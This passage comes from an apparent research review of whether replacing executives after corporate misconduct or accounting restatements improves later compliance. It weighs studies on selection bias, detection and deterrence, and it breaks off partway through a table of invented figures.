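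The new executive's skills may also explain part of this. *Repairing organizational legitimacy following information technology (IT) material weaknesses* (2016) found that companies repaired these weaknesses sooner when they appointed a new finance chief with IT expertise or upgraded their financial reporting system. The two studies are compatible if most new finance chiefs lack such expertise, because changing the finance chief could then have close to no effect on average even though the right appointment helps. According to Dao and colleagues' summary, Li, Sun and Ettredge (2010) likewise found that turnover might not improve internal controls unless the new executive was significantly better qualified than the old one.

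Companies may choose better-qualified people after a failure. In *An investigation of financial expertise improvement among CFOs hired following restatements*, Xu and Zhao (2016) compared changes of finance chief between 2003 and 2010 at 80 restating companies and 80 similar companies that had not restated. The restating companies were somewhat more likely to hire a finance chief with more accounting knowledge, and the improvement was greater when the restatement covered more years. Xu and Zhao acknowledge that the evidence is not strong, perhaps because the sample is small, and they leave it to others to find out whether these companies restated again.

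These findings make replacement look more useful than the studies of violations do, but repair is an easier test to pass. A company that has publicly admitted a weakness is under pressure to fix it whoever is in charge. A repaired control also only reduces the opportunity for misconduct, because executives who want to falsify the accounts can often override it.

### When regulators push managers out

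Bank supervisors can press for a change of management even when there has been no scandal. *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance* (Palvia, 2008) draws on their confidential ratings. Palvia worked at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. His data covered about 3,000 small banks between 1985 and 1994, with more than 74,000 quarterly observations. Examiners rated each bank's management from 1 (best) to 5, taking into account its compliance with banking law, its competence and any tendency towards self-dealing.

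Palvia found that banks with poor ratings replaced their senior officers more often, even after he allowed for financial performance. Banks were more profitable after turnover that was linked to poor ratings, which suggests that outside pressure can push out managers who were bad at their jobs. Higher profits are weak evidence of better compliance, though, because a bank can also raise its profits by getting better at evading the law. Palvia notes that replacing managers might not improve governance if regulators had forced out otherwise competent managers mainly over compliance issues. His measure of turnover also includes retirements, demotions and deaths among the top three officers.

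*Punish one, teach a hundred* examined what happened at Chinese listed companies after regulators punished a firm and its executives. Misstatements decreased at the punished firm but increased at innocent firms that shared the punished executives. The study does not compare firms that removed executives with firms that kept them, so it does not settle whether removal reduces later offending. But it does show how a comparison limited to the original offender could overstate the improvement, because it would miss the increase at other firms.

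### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the studies that relate a change of executive to later violations or to the repair of controls.

| Study | Companies | Change of executive | Later outcome | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Koper | 43 manufacturers over 22 years | Any change of top management | Antitrust offences | Generally fewer |
| Dao and colleagues | 1,485 firm-years with restatements, 2004–2005 | Chief executive or finance chief replaced after a restatement | Another restatement | More likely |
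| *Reoccurrence Of Financial Restatements* (dissertation) | 460 earnings restatements, 2003–2004 | Chief executive or finance chief replaced | Another restatement within three years | Less likely |
| *Meet the new boss* (thesis) | S&P 1500, 2000–2024 | Chief executive dismissed after misconduct | Further violation of any kind | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | Companies with weak IT controls | Chief executive replaced | Repair of the weakness | More likely |
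| Li and colleagues | Companies with weak IT controls | Finance chief replaced | Repair of the weakness | No improvement |
| *Repairing organizational legitimacy following information technology (IT) material weaknesses* | Companies with weak IT controls | New finance chief with IT expertise | Time taken to repair the weakness | Sooner |

The conflict between Dao and colleagues and the Morgan State dissertation is the hardest to explain, because they measured nearly the same thing. Both samples include restatements from 2004, so the period can't account for much of the conflict, but the kind of restatement might. According to Moore and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office counted 1,390 restatements in the four years from July 2002 to June 2006, leaving out routine corrections. Dao and colleagues have more than that from two years alone, so their sample probably includes many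 minor corrections. The dissertation has 460 from two years and covers only restatements of earnings, which suggests that its restatements were more serious.

Boards seldom dismiss anyone over a minor correction. An executive who leaves shortly after one is likelier to have retired, taken a better offer or left over poor results, and poor results also tempt the next management to make the accounts look better than they are. After a serious restatement, more of the departures will be dismissals. If this explanation is right, replacement helps when it removes someone responsible for a serious failure and otherwise only disrupts the firm. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

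The type of violation may explain why Simpson and Koper found a much better result than Dao and colleagues. The disruption from replacing executives makes a price-fixing agreement harder to sustain, and it also makes accurate accounts harder to produce, because they depend on experienced people doing routine work properly. Replacing executives could therefore reduce antitrust offences but increase restatements. A study that pools violations of every kind, like the Radboud thesis, could then find no overall difference because the two effects partly cancel out.

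Counting every departure also dilutes any effect of removal. By the figures from Desai and colleagues (60% against 35%), only about 42% of the restating companies that lost a top manager did so because of the restatement. Suppose that removing a manager for that reason cut the chance of another restatement from 38% to 28%, and that ordinary departures had no effect. The average for all companies that changed managers would then be about 34%. The ten-point benefit would look like a four-point one, which would usually go undetected in a sample of 460. The Radboud thesis avoids most of this dilution by counting only dismissals, but that leaves it with far fewer cases.

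## How far can these comparisons be trusted?

These comparisons are weak evidence about whether removing executives improves later compliance. The studies compare firms that replaced their executives with firms that kept them, which is a fair test only if both groups would otherwise have behaved alike. Boards tend to remove executives after the worst failures, and new executives may uncover old violations, so removal can look harmful even when it helps. It can also look helpful when it does nothing, because firms caught in an unusually bad year tend to improve whoever runs them, and removal often comes with fines, monitors and new controls.

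### Boards remove executives after worse failures

A selection effect is a misleading difference between groups that arises because the firms that removed executives already differed from the others. The most obvious such difference is the severity of the failure, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can distort a result.

Suppose the authorities catch 200 firms, 100 for severe offences and 100 for mild ones. If every firm kept its chief executive, 40% of the severe offenders and 20% of the mild offenders would offend again. Removing the chief executive cuts each rate by a quarter, to 30% and 15%. Boards remove the chief executive in 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

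| Invented example | Severe offenders | Mild offenders | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive removed | 24 of 80 repeat | 3 of 20 repeat | 27 of 100 repeat (27%) |
| Chief executive kept | 8 of 20 repeat | 16 of 80 repeat | 24 of 100 repeat (24%) |

If the boards had chosen at random which chief executives to remove, the rates would have been 22.5% with removal and 30% without. A researcher who looked only at the last column would instead conclude that removal made firms slightly worse.

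The usual remedy is to compare severe offenders with severe offenders and mild with mild, but this works only if researchers can measure severity well. Suppose the researcher in this example puts a quarter of the severe cases in the mild group and a quarter of the mild cases in the severe group. The benefit of removal then disappears from both comparisons. About 29% of the firms labelled severe offend again whether or not they removed anyone, and among those labelled mild, the rates are 24% with removal and 22% without.

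Real failures vary widely in severity. Hennes and colleagues found that share prices fell by 14% when companies announced a deliberate irregularity, compared with 2% for an honest error. Most of the irregularities led to class actions alleging fraud, while the errors led to only one lawsuit.

There is direct evidence that the severity of a failure affects which executives leave. Land (2010), in *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud*, studied companies that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999. The more severe the restatement, the more likely the company was to change its chief executive within a year. The companies that changed chief executive were also more likely to face SEC enforcement over their accounting in the years that followed.

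If we counted that enforcement as repeat offending, a change of chief executive would seem to lead to fraud. Land instead treats the enforcement as a sign that fraud had taken place. Most likely, boards replaced chief executives where the accounts had been fraudulent, and the SEC later acted against the same companies over the same accounts. It is also possible, for instance, that the departure drew the SEC's attention or that a successor handed over evidence the predecessor would have withheld. In either case, we could learn little from the later enforcement about how the company behaved under its new leader.

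Selection by severity also occurs outside accounting. In a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Houdijk found that companies replaced their chief executives in response to enforcement over non-financial misconduct, and did so more often when the enforcement action was larger.

This makes the unfavourable results in the previous section weaker evidence against removal. Dao and colleagues found more repeat restatements after a change of managers, but severity alone could produce that pattern. The same doubt applies, perhaps more strongly, to the null result in *Meet the new boss*, because the thesis counts only dismissals, and a board needs a better reason to dismiss someone than to let them retire. Removal could therefore have a real benefit that this result doesn't show.

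Selection can also make removal look more effective than it is. A board that dismisses a profitable chief executive over a breach probably takes compliance more seriously than most boards, and its firm might have improved anyway. Researchers can roughly measure the severity of a breach by the size of the fine or the fall in the share price, but they have no good measure of how much a board cares about compliance.

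The choice of successor raises a similar problem. Gomulya and Boeker found that firms with more severe restatements tended to appoint people who had already been chief executives or had experience turning companies around. If compliance is later worse under these successors than under others, the reason may be that their firms had more serious problems to begin with.

### A successor may uncover more

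Researchers count recorded violations, and that number depends on the detection rate, the share of violations that someone discovers and records. Suppose a firm commits 40 violations a year under its old chief executive and 30 under the new one. The new chief executive also improves the internal audit and encourages staff to report problems, raising the detection rate from 50% to 70%. Recorded violations then rise from 20 to 21 (40 × 0.5 and 30 × 0.7), even though the firm commits a quarter fewer violations. In this example, any new detection rate above about 67% would hide the improvement.

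Management has a good deal of influence over whether the misstatements that lead to restatements are detected. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that managers, internal auditors or other insiders prompted 58% of the restatements that US public companies announced between 2002 and September 2005. The share of companies announcing a restatement rose from 3.7% to 6.8% over the same period. Industry observers told the GAO they had expected an increase because managers, auditors and regulators were paying more attention to the quality of accounts.

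The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal shows how many more problems new scrutiny can uncover. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers also examined those companies more closely. Over the next two years, they restated earlier accounts about three times as often as other large companies, although there was no sign that their accounts had been less honest before. A new chief executive is unlikely to bring that much scrutiny, but even a much smaller increase would reverse the result in the invented example.

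New auditors may have a similar effect in ordinary times. *Changing Auditors?* (2025) reports figures from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, on serious restatements between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of them followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while about 11% of all companies changed auditor in an average year. The new auditors may have found what their predecessors missed, or troubled companies may be more likely to lose their auditors.

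Dating each violation by when the firm committed it keeps a predecessor's offences from counting against the successor. Dao and colleagues did something close to this when they attributed most of the later restatements to the new management. The comparison is still uncertain, because a company that has become better at finding errors will also find more of its new ones.

The bias reverses if detection gets worse. A successor eager to show improvement may discourage staff from reporting problems, and inspectors who see the departure as a fresh start may visit less often. Recorded violations would then fall even if conduct had not changed.

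Official statistics can't show which of these is happening. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a Texas Law Review article, notes that the US government does not measure rates of corporate crime as it does for other crimes. The article instead uses sources such as whistleblowers' tips to the SEC and banks' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders. Both had increased, but the article acknowledges that growing awareness of whistleblower rewards and more careful reporting by banks could explain part of the rise.

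### Firms caught in a bad year tend to improve anyway

If 1,000 identical firms each had a 10% chance of a recorded violation in any year, about 100 would have one in the first year. Only about 10 of those 100 would have another in the second year. The number of these firms with violations would fall by 90%, although nothing about them had changed. If all 100 had replaced their chief executives in between, the new executives would seem to have caused the fall.

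Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to chance, so the next result tends to be more ordinary. Simpson and Koper found that some real firms are persistent offenders, so the fall after a bad year will be smaller than in the imaginary firms. Simple before-and-after figures will still make removal look more effective than it is.

Comparing offenders that removed someone with offenders that did not removes much of the problem, because the authorities caught both groups. But it does not help if boards act mainly after exceptionally bad years. Suppose two firms average one safety incident a year. This year, one has three by chance and its board dismisses the chief executive, while the other has one. Next year, both have one. The firm with the new chief executive has improved by two incidents relative to the other, but the difference is due to luck.

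Firms that remove executives tend to have had more severe failures, which can make removal look either worse or better than it is, depending on what caused the failure and what the researcher measures. If the failure came from lasting trouble at the firm, comparing later violations will make removal look worse. If it was partly bad luck, comparing the amount of improvement will make removal look better. Records from several years before the failure help to distinguish lasting trouble from bad luck.

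Both problems are less likely to have affected Simpson and Koper's favourable result, because many of the management changes they counted presumably had nothing to do with a scandal. But they relied on reported offences, so a change in detection could still have affected the result.

### Removal comes with fines, monitors and new controls

When a firm removes its chief executive after a compliance failure, that is seldom the only change. Prosecutors may also impose a fine and new compliance duties through a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, in which they hold back or drop charges if the firm meets set conditions. They may also require a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks on the firm's compliance and reports on it. If conduct then improves, a study that records only the departure will attribute all of the improvement to the change of chief executive.

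Suppose removing the chief executive has no effect on later compliance, but new controls cut the chance of another violation from 40% to 30%. If 80% of the firms that removed their chief executive introduced such controls, compared with 30% of the other firms, then 32% of the first group and 37% of the second would commit another violation. Removal would seem to prevent about one repeat violation in seven.

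The favourable result in *Reoccurrence Of Financial Restatements* may partly reflect changes of auditor and disclosures of control problems, which, like changes of manager, usually follow restatements. Executives also often leave in the same year, so a study of chief executives can pick up the effect of a new finance chief. Pupecki (2024) reports in *Restatements and their ripple effects insights* that 30% of companies that restated in 2023 changed their finance chief that year and 22% changed their chief executive, compared with 19% and 15% of other companies.

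Researchers can adjust statistically for the other changes firms made, but only if enough firms made one change without the others. Even then, adjusting for reforms that the new executive ordered would remove part of the replacement's effect from the estimate.

A monitor also looks for violations, so recorded offences may rise even if the monitor improves conduct. Researchers making the comparison could then blame the new chief executive for the increase.

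### How researchers have tried to correct for these problems

The problem of detection has received the most systematic treatment. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, start from a simple fact about restatements:

P(recorded misstatement) = P(misstatement) × P(detection, given a misstatement)

An ordinary statistical analysis estimates only the combined chance that a misstatement occurs and is detected. Barton and colleagues recommend a bivariate probit model, which estimates the chance of a misstatement and the chance of detection together. Researchers could use it to find, for example, that a new chief executive makes misstatements less likely but detection more likely. To separate the two effects reliably, they need data on a factor that affects only one of the probabilities, and such a factor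 is hard to find. Barton and colleagues reanalysed three earlier restatement studies with this model and concluded that separating the two probabilities matters.

Another approach is to estimate the risk of misreporting from a company's published accounts. Dechow and colleagues (2011) developed one such measure, the F-score, from companies against which the SEC had brought accounting cases. A company can have a high score even if nobody has accused it of misreporting. But the score reflects the kinds of misreporting that the SEC chose to pursue. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and note that samples based on shareholder lawsuits, control violations or restatements have similar problems.

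In one part of *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter (2022) and Katharina Weiß followed chief executives and finance chiefs from company to company between 1995 and 2016 to see how far misreporting depended on who held each post. The individual mattered in both posts, whether they measured misreporting by restatements or by the score. This indirectly supports removal, since replacing an executive can itself reduce misreporting only if it matters who holds the job.

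Kutter and Weiß also tried to deal with selection by repeating the analysis with departures that boards were unlikely to have chosen, such as deaths and retirements at 63 or older. The results were similar, but this left only 85 chief executives and 69 finance chiefs whose influence they could estimate. They also point out that a board still chooses the replacement after a sudden death. The age cutoff will also include some executives whom the board quietly pushed out.

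### What a convincing study would need

The best test would be to remove executives at random from firms that had just had a compliance failure, but no board or court would agree to that. The next best test is to study departures caused by something unrelated to the firm's prospects. *Good and bad CEOs* (2026) uses deaths, identifying 449 chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly, for example in car accidents or plane crashes. Sudden deaths make the better test because a long illness gives the board time to prepare and may affect how the firm is run before the chief executive dies.

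A researcher could compare firms whose chief executive died soon after a compliance failure with similar offenders whose chief executive survived, but there would be very few such deaths. If one in twenty of the 449 companies had restated its accounts in the previous year, about the rate the GAO found, the sample would contain about 22 such deaths. A study would need about 540 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit if the repeat rate fell from 30% to 22.5%, as in the first invented example.

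Comparisons based on chief executives' deaths also can't measure every effect people expect removal to have. They show what happens when someone else takes over, but a death gives the successor no reason to fear dismissal over the next breach. Customers and regulators also have no reason to see a death as a sign that the board has dealt with the problem, so these comparisons can't show whether removal relieves the pressure for reform.

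A legal cut-off would allow a more reliable comparison. Suppose a regulator had to disqualify the chief executive whenever a fine exceeded 5% of a firm's revenue. Firms fined 4.9% and 5.1% would have committed similarly serious offences, but only the second group would lose their chief executives. Researchers could compare the two groups' later compliance, provided that regulators did not adjust fines to fall on one side of the cut-off and that no other penalty started at the same point. They could make a similar comparison if cases were randomly assigned to officials who differed in how readily they removed executives but not in the other penalties they imposed.

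Even then, the result would depend on how the researchers counted violations. They would need several years of records from before the failure, and the dates when each later offence took place and was discovered. Ideally, inspectors would also visit both groups equally often, at random, without knowing which firms had changed their leaders.

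## Does a new chief executive change conduct or mainly the firm's reputation?

A new chief executive can change how a firm behaves, since the number of violations at a firm varies with who leads it. But researchers cannot yet say which successors will improve compliance. Investors respond best to outsiders, although outsiders have no better record on later compliance than insiders. Firms that replace their leaders also seem to regain investors' trust sooner, but they can do so without behaving any better.

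### How much depends on the person at the top

The broadest estimate comes from the first study in Kutter's dissertation. It uses 28,590 violations at US listed companies between 2000 and 2018, which brought $57 billion in penalties from more than 50 federal agencies. The difficulty is separating the leader's influence from the firm's, and the solution is to follow chief executives who change employer. Suppose a firm averages ten violations a year under a chief executive who then moves to a firm that has averaged four. If the second firm's count rises to eight, the person probably matters. If it stays at four, the trouble more likely lay with the first firm. In simplified form, the model is:

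violations = firm effect + year effect + chief-executive effect + size, debt and other measured traits + error

Differences between chief executives accounted for 57% of the variation the model explained in whether a firm had a violation in a given year, and lasting differences between firms accounted for 34%. Differences between chief executives also accounted for 56% of the explained variation in the number of violations and 65% in the size of the penalties.

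These shares are probably too high. Of the 626 chief executives in the analysis, 477 did not move between firms, and the model's estimate of their effect includes whatever else changed during their tenure, such as a new mine or a campaign of inspections. The model also has so many variables that it would appear to explain about a quarter of the variation in random numbers, based on the gap between its raw and adjusted fit. This is a minor problem for the number of violations, where the model explains 81% of the variation, but a serious one for the likelihood of financial offences, where it explains only 33%. Kutter found no significant chief-executive effect when looking only at accounting fraud and other securities violations.

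Research on removing executives has most often examined false accounts, which may be the kind of offence for which chief executives matter least. Kutter and Weiß found that both the chief executive and the finance chief matter for misreporting, but that the finance chief matters more. Knowing who the chief executive was added 3.8 percentage points to the share of misreporting they could explain, while knowing who the finance chief was added 12.2 points. The gap was wider for fraud. Leone and Liu found that some boards made a scapegoat of the finance chief, but those boards may have removed the right person.

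Chief executives with more workplace safety violations also tended to have more environmental and employment violations, but not more financial ones. A candidate with no financial violations may therefore be no safer a choice to run a chemical company than a candidate with some.

Boards may also be choosing chief executives for the wrong quality. Kutter measured chief executives' ability by how efficiently their firms turned resources into revenue, compared with others in the industry. Among firms with at least one violation, those whose chief executive was one standard deviation more able had 2.1% more violations and 9.4% higher penalties. The effect is small and held only for non-financial offences, but a board that responds to a safety failure by hiring the most commercially able person available should not expect compliance to improve as a result.

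None of this shows whether removals help on average. If leaders differ, some successors will be better than the person they replace and others worse. A board can see only the recorded violations, which depend on the firm and on luck as well as on the leader.

### Moving the risk to another firm

If offending depends partly on the person, removing an executive may move the problem to the next employer. Desai and colleagues and Lel both found that executives who left after public failures had poor job prospects, which limits this risk. Executives who leave before any trouble becomes public may not have the same difficulty finding work.

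The SEC generally investigates in private, and firms do not have to disclose an investigation. Holzman, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ship*, found that chief executives were more likely to leave while the public was unaware of an investigation. The extra departures came in the months before disclosure when the investigation later became public, and shortly after the investigation began when it never did. These chief executives later found new posts about as often as those who left firms not under SEC investigation.

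An earlier version of the paper also reported that hiring a previously investigated chief executive made the new employer more likely to be investigated. The abstract of the August 2025 version doesn't mention this result, so the revision may have dropped it. If it is right, the obvious explanation is that the chief executive behaved the same way in the new job. But the SEC may also monitor people it has investigated before, which would make an investigation of the new employer more likely even if its conduct were no worse.

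Some evidence suggests that the SEC's attention to a firm can depend on who runs it. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* found that firms run by their founders were 18% more likely than the average firm to face a secret SEC investigation. Yet these firms were less likely to face shareholder lawsuits than firms with other chief executives, and their profits contained fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers can manipulate. The paper attributes the SEC's interest mainly to the founders' personal characteristics, such as their power.

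Other research suggests that some executives do take bad habits to new employers. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, Davidson, Dey and Smith compared SEC accounting cases with executives' personal legal records, including speeding tickets. Chief executives and finance chiefs with earlier infractions were more likely to be named as perpetrators of fraud. This is only a correlation, and a speeding ticket is a poor reason to reject a candidate. But the researchers suggest that the explanation is a low regard for rules, and if they are right, moving to another firm is unlikely to change that attitude.

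A quiet, negotiated exit carries the most risk for other firms, because the next board may hire the executive without knowing what happened. Suppose a chief executive adds three violations a year wherever he or she works. When the first firm hires an average replacement, its violations fall by three a year, and the next employer's rise by three. A study that follows only the first firm will show an improvement, even though the total across the two firms is unchanged.

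### Insiders, outsiders and successors with charity ties

Boards can't observe how a candidate will affect compliance, so they have to rely on what they can see, such as whether the candidate already works for the firm. Simpson and Koper found that whether the new chief executive came from inside the firm made no difference to later antitrust offences, and the Radboud thesis found no benefit from appointing outsiders after dismissals.

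*Insider CEOs and Corporate Misconduct* (2025), a Chinese study, covers 2,065 listed companies between 2013 and 2023. About 70% were led by insiders, meaning people who had worked at the company before taking the top job. These companies had 16.6% fewer recorded incidents of misconduct than comparable companies led by outsiders. One explanation in the paper is that insiders have spent years building a reputation within the firm and don't want to damage it. Outsiders know less about the business and are under pressure to show results quickly, which may tempt them to cut corners.

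The result is a weaker guide to replacing executives than it looks. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between companies, those led by insiders had about 33% fewer incidents than those led by outsiders (calculated from the study's coefficient). Adjusting for factors such as size, profitability and industry halved that gap. Unmeasured differences could explain some of the rest, because a troubled company has more reason to look outside for a leader.

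The researchers tried several ways of dealing with this. In one, they counted the Confucian temples within 100 kilometres of each company's registered address, assuming that Confucian culture makes a company more likely to promote insiders but has no direct effect on misconduct. The second assumption is hard to accept, since a culture that encourages loyalty to a firm might also discourage cheating. The other checks, including a comparison of closely matched companies, gave similar results but could not rule out unmeasured differences either.

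The sample is also a poor match for the question. It includes chief executives whatever the reason for their appointment, and leaves out financially distressed companies, some of which may have been distressed because of a scandal. An insider who takes over a healthy company in an orderly succession is in a very different position from one who takes over after a fraud and may have worked closely with the people responsible.

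Differences between offences may explain some of the disagreement. *Insider CEOs and Corporate Misconduct* cites a study of US firms by Kuang and colleagues (2014), in which outsiders were more likely to manipulate reported earnings, and one by González and colleagues (2019), which found, much as Simpson and Koper had, that internal succession did not significantly predict price-fixing. A chief executive under pressure can distort the accounts with the help of a few colleagues, but a cartel depends on arrangements with other firms, which may have begun before the chief executive was appointed.

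Some researchers have instead looked for signs of character, such as service to a charity. This service shows some concern for other people, and a board might hope that the concern carries over to running a company. *Meet the new boss*, the Radboud thesis, found no such benefit. According to the thesis, *Searching for a Sign* (2022), by Connelly and three co-authors, did link certain characteristics of successors to less misconduct.

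The thesis's explanation that this link may not hold after misconduct is odd, because *Searching for a Sign* is also about what happens "in the wake of corporate misconduct", according to its subtitle. The two studies more likely disagree because they used different samples or measures, or because the thesis covered too few dismissals to detect a benefit. For now, charity ties are a weak basis for choosing a successor, and they are also easy to acquire for show.

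### The scapegoat argument

Critics of removal argue that it mainly shifts the blame. Moore and colleagues make this argument most fully, drawing on research into stigma, the lasting disgrace that makes others expect less of a person or firm. They argue that after misconduct, outsiders look for someone to hold responsible, and the chief executive is the most visible candidate. Once the chief executive is removed, outsiders attach the disgrace to that person instead of the firm, and the pressure for reform eases.

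Dismissing the chief executive and hiring an outsider is well suited to repairing a firm's reputation. According to *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?*, people commonly see the combination as a sign that the firm is committed to preventing further misconduct.

Investors' reactions to a chief executive's departure depend heavily on who comes next, so the crudest form of the argument, that they only want someone removed, is wrong. Gangloff and colleagues found that investors rewarded firms by 3.85% for naming an outsider, but reacted most negatively when firms appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor.

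The type of failure matters too. Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues report in *Investor Perceptions Of Ceo Successor Selection* that after a failure of competence, investors welcomed an outsider but were indifferent to inside and interim successors. The investors seem to have been judging who could fix the problem more than looking for someone to blame.

Moore and colleagues tested what happens when a firm with a new chief executive has to admit misconduct. They examined 437 restatements, using the change in each firm's share price from two days before the announcement to one day after. To remove the effect of general market movements, they calculated an abnormal return for each day:

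abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share price normally moves with the market, estimated from earlier prices. The average abnormal return over the four days was about −5.3% for a first restatement and −2.0% for a later one. When the chief executive was a recently appointed outsider, the abnormal return was 4.8 percentage points higher than when the firm had not changed its leader, after allowing for the type of restatement and other differences. Appointing an insider made no significant difference to the return.

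Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that a firm can transfer its disgrace to a departing chief executive, though they call this part of their findings relatively weak. Only about 49 of the restatements involved a new outsider, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. They also counted a chief executive as new if he or she arrived in the calendar year of the restatement or the year before, so someone appointed in October could count as already in place for a restatement announced the previous March.

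Investors could have reacted more mildly for sensible reasons, without being fooled. An outsider who takes over in January and corrects the accounts in June is probably correcting a predecessor's work, so investors have less cause for alarm than if the people who produced the false accounts were still in charge. They may also have suspected something when the old chief executive left, in which case part of the fall in the share price came earlier.

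Moore and colleagues argue that hiring an outsider gives the firm a licence to offend again. Their data show a smaller market penalty, but not that this led any firm to reoffend. They also expected an outsider to benefit repeat offenders more than first offenders. The difference was not significant, but with only 23 cases of an outsider in place at a later restatement, they had little chance of detecting one.

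The better evidence for the scapegoat argument is that investors prefer outside successors, even though outsiders do not reliably improve later conduct. Outsiders did no better than insiders in Simpson and Koper's data or in the Radboud thesis, and they did worse in China. Investors may have good commercial reasons for their preference, but they do not seem to be identifying the successors who will comply.

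### Whether regained trust means better conduct

Accounting researchers have a more patient measure of reputation than the share price on the day of an announcement. When investors trust a company's accounts, its share price responds strongly to unexpected profits. When they don't, they discount the news. The strength of the response is the earnings response coefficient, b in this equation:

share return = a + b × unexpected earnings

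Chen, Cheng and Lo (2014), in *Is the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements Short-Lived?*, tracked this coefficient after restatements. It stayed low for close to three years after serious restatements but recovered within about a quarter after others. CPA Practice Advisor's *Earnings Restatements Can Cause Long-Term Loss of Credibility* (2014) gives the figures. The researchers examined 1,208 restatements announced between 1997 and 2006 and classed 343 as serious because they involved fraud, an irregularity or an independent investigation. After these, the coefficient fell from about 3.3 to an average of 1.45 over the next 11 quarters. On the usual definition, profits that beat expectations by 1% of the share price would have raised the price by about 3.3% before a serious restatement, but by less than half as much afterwards.

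Companies that acted promptly recovered sooner. About 27% of the serious group dismissed both the chief executive and the finance chief within a year, 30% replaced the chair of the board's audit committee and 15% dismissed the auditor. At companies that took one of these steps, the loss of trust ended by the fourth or fifth quarter. An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings*, found no loss of trust at companies that changed how they governed their financial reporting.

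Companies that changed the audit committee chair or the auditor also recovered sooner, so these results aren't specific to removing executives. How quickly a company detects its errors may also be part of the explanation. *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility* found that trust fell less at firms that detected their misstatements sooner. Such firms are probably better run in other ways, and may also be quicker to dismiss the people responsible.

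Even if replacing leaders restores investors' trust, that does not show that the company's accounts are now accurate, because investors can also trust false accounts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, investors responded to reported profits more than twice as strongly in the five quarters before the restatement as they did afterwards, although some of the companies were publishing false figures at the time.

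Investors also have to judge by what they can see. They learn of a new chief executive on the day of the appointment, but may not see a rewritten bonus scheme or a better internal audit for years. They also care about the value of their shares. The coefficient measures only their confidence in the accounts, and they may have good reason to believe a company's profit figures while it continues to pollute a river.

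Dao and colleagues found that companies that replaced their managers were more likely to restate again, while Chen and colleagues found that such companies regained investors' trust sooner. The study periods overlap, so if both findings reflect the effects of replacement, investors were quickest to trust some of the companies most likely to restate again. That would strongly support the scapegoat argument. But Dao and colleagues' sample probably includes many minor corrections, so the two findings may not describe the same kind of company.

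Defenders of removal can reply that trust is useful even if the firm has not yet earned it. Reform takes time and money, because a company has to rebuild its controls, retrain its staff and perhaps give up profitable business that depended on breaking the rules. This is harder when its shares are falling, lenders want higher interest and good employees are leaving. A successor who fears being dismissed over poor results also has more reason to manipulate them. By restoring confidence, removal could give the new leader a year or two to report disappointing figures honestly without losing the job.

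I find this reply plausible, but the same confidence makes it easier to do nothing. A successor who wants to reform the firm can use the time to do so, but one who doesn't will face fewer questions. The difference should show before the firm's next recorded violation, for example in how much it spends on controls, whether bonuses still reward the old behaviour and whether the managers of the offending division are still there. A more direct test would follow firms that regained trust at different speeds after similar failures and compare their later violations. Those that recovered quickly should offend less than the rest if removal gives firms time that they use well, and at least as often if it mainly relieves them of pressure.

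## Does the threat of personal penalties deter executives?

Personal penalties seem to change how executives divide and document their responsibilities, but the evidence that they reduce violations is weak. Most senior managers at UK banks and insurers say behaviour has improved since 2016, when new rules began to make them answerable for defined areas, yet regulators have penalized very few of them. Since 2022, chief executives in South Korea have risked prosecution over deaths at work. Such deaths fell in 2023, but mostly at workplaces the law did not yet cover. Evidence from pooled studies of corporate deterrence is stronger for regulation than for punishment alone.

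### What an executive stands to lose

The earlier formula for an executive's expected cost needs one refinement. About 11% of chief executives leave in an ordinary year anyway, so only the chance of removal that detection adds should count:

expected loss = chance of detection × added chance of removal if detected × loss from removal

Suppose the chance of detection is 30%, detection raises the chance of removal by 25 percentage points, and removal would cost the executive $20 million. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $1.5 million, so a violation that brings the executive $2 million in bonuses is still financially worthwhile. If boards acted more often, so that detection raised the chance of removal by 50 points, the expected loss would be $3 million, which is more than the bonuses. The expected loss equals the bonuses when detection raises the chance of removal by about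 33 points.

Real boards seem to fall short of that threshold. With the 10.7-point rise in turnover that Garrett and colleagues estimated for companies settling federal criminal cases, the expected loss in this example is about $640,000. In the sample of Beneish and colleagues, 43% of chief executives lost their jobs after deliberate misreporting. Subtracting the ordinary 11% leaves an added chance of about 32 points and an expected loss of about $1.9 million. If the gain and the chance of detection were the same, this executive's gain would far exceed the expected loss for paying a bribe and slightly exceed it for falsifying the accounts.

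Severance can cancel the deterrent effect of a tougher board. If a separation agreement returns $8 million of the $20 million, the executive's expected loss is $1.8 million even with the doubled chance of removal, and the violation is profitable again. Insurance weakens the threat of removal less than the threat of other penalties, because companies commonly buy policies that cover their directors' legal costs but no policy can restore a career. *Power Without Responsibility*, a report by the British anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, recommends that UK regulators examine how such insurance affects enforcement.

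Executives also respond to how likely they think detection is, and they may greatly underestimate it. An executive who puts the chance at 10% instead of 30% sees an expected loss of $500,000, and doubling the chance of removal raises that only to $1 million. A harsher board would not deter this executive, but more frequent inspections might.

The formula fits worst when nobody intended the failure. A chief executive does not weigh the gain from a fatal accident, so the threat can only affect how much effort goes into preventing one. Suppose the yearly chance of such an accident is 10% without proper precautions and 4% with them, and that deaths are always discovered. Removal again costs $20 million. The board removes the chief executive after 25% of accidents, or after 5% if it believes the precautions were reasonable.

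| Invented example | Expected yearly loss to the chief executive |
|---|---|
| No precautions | $500,000 |
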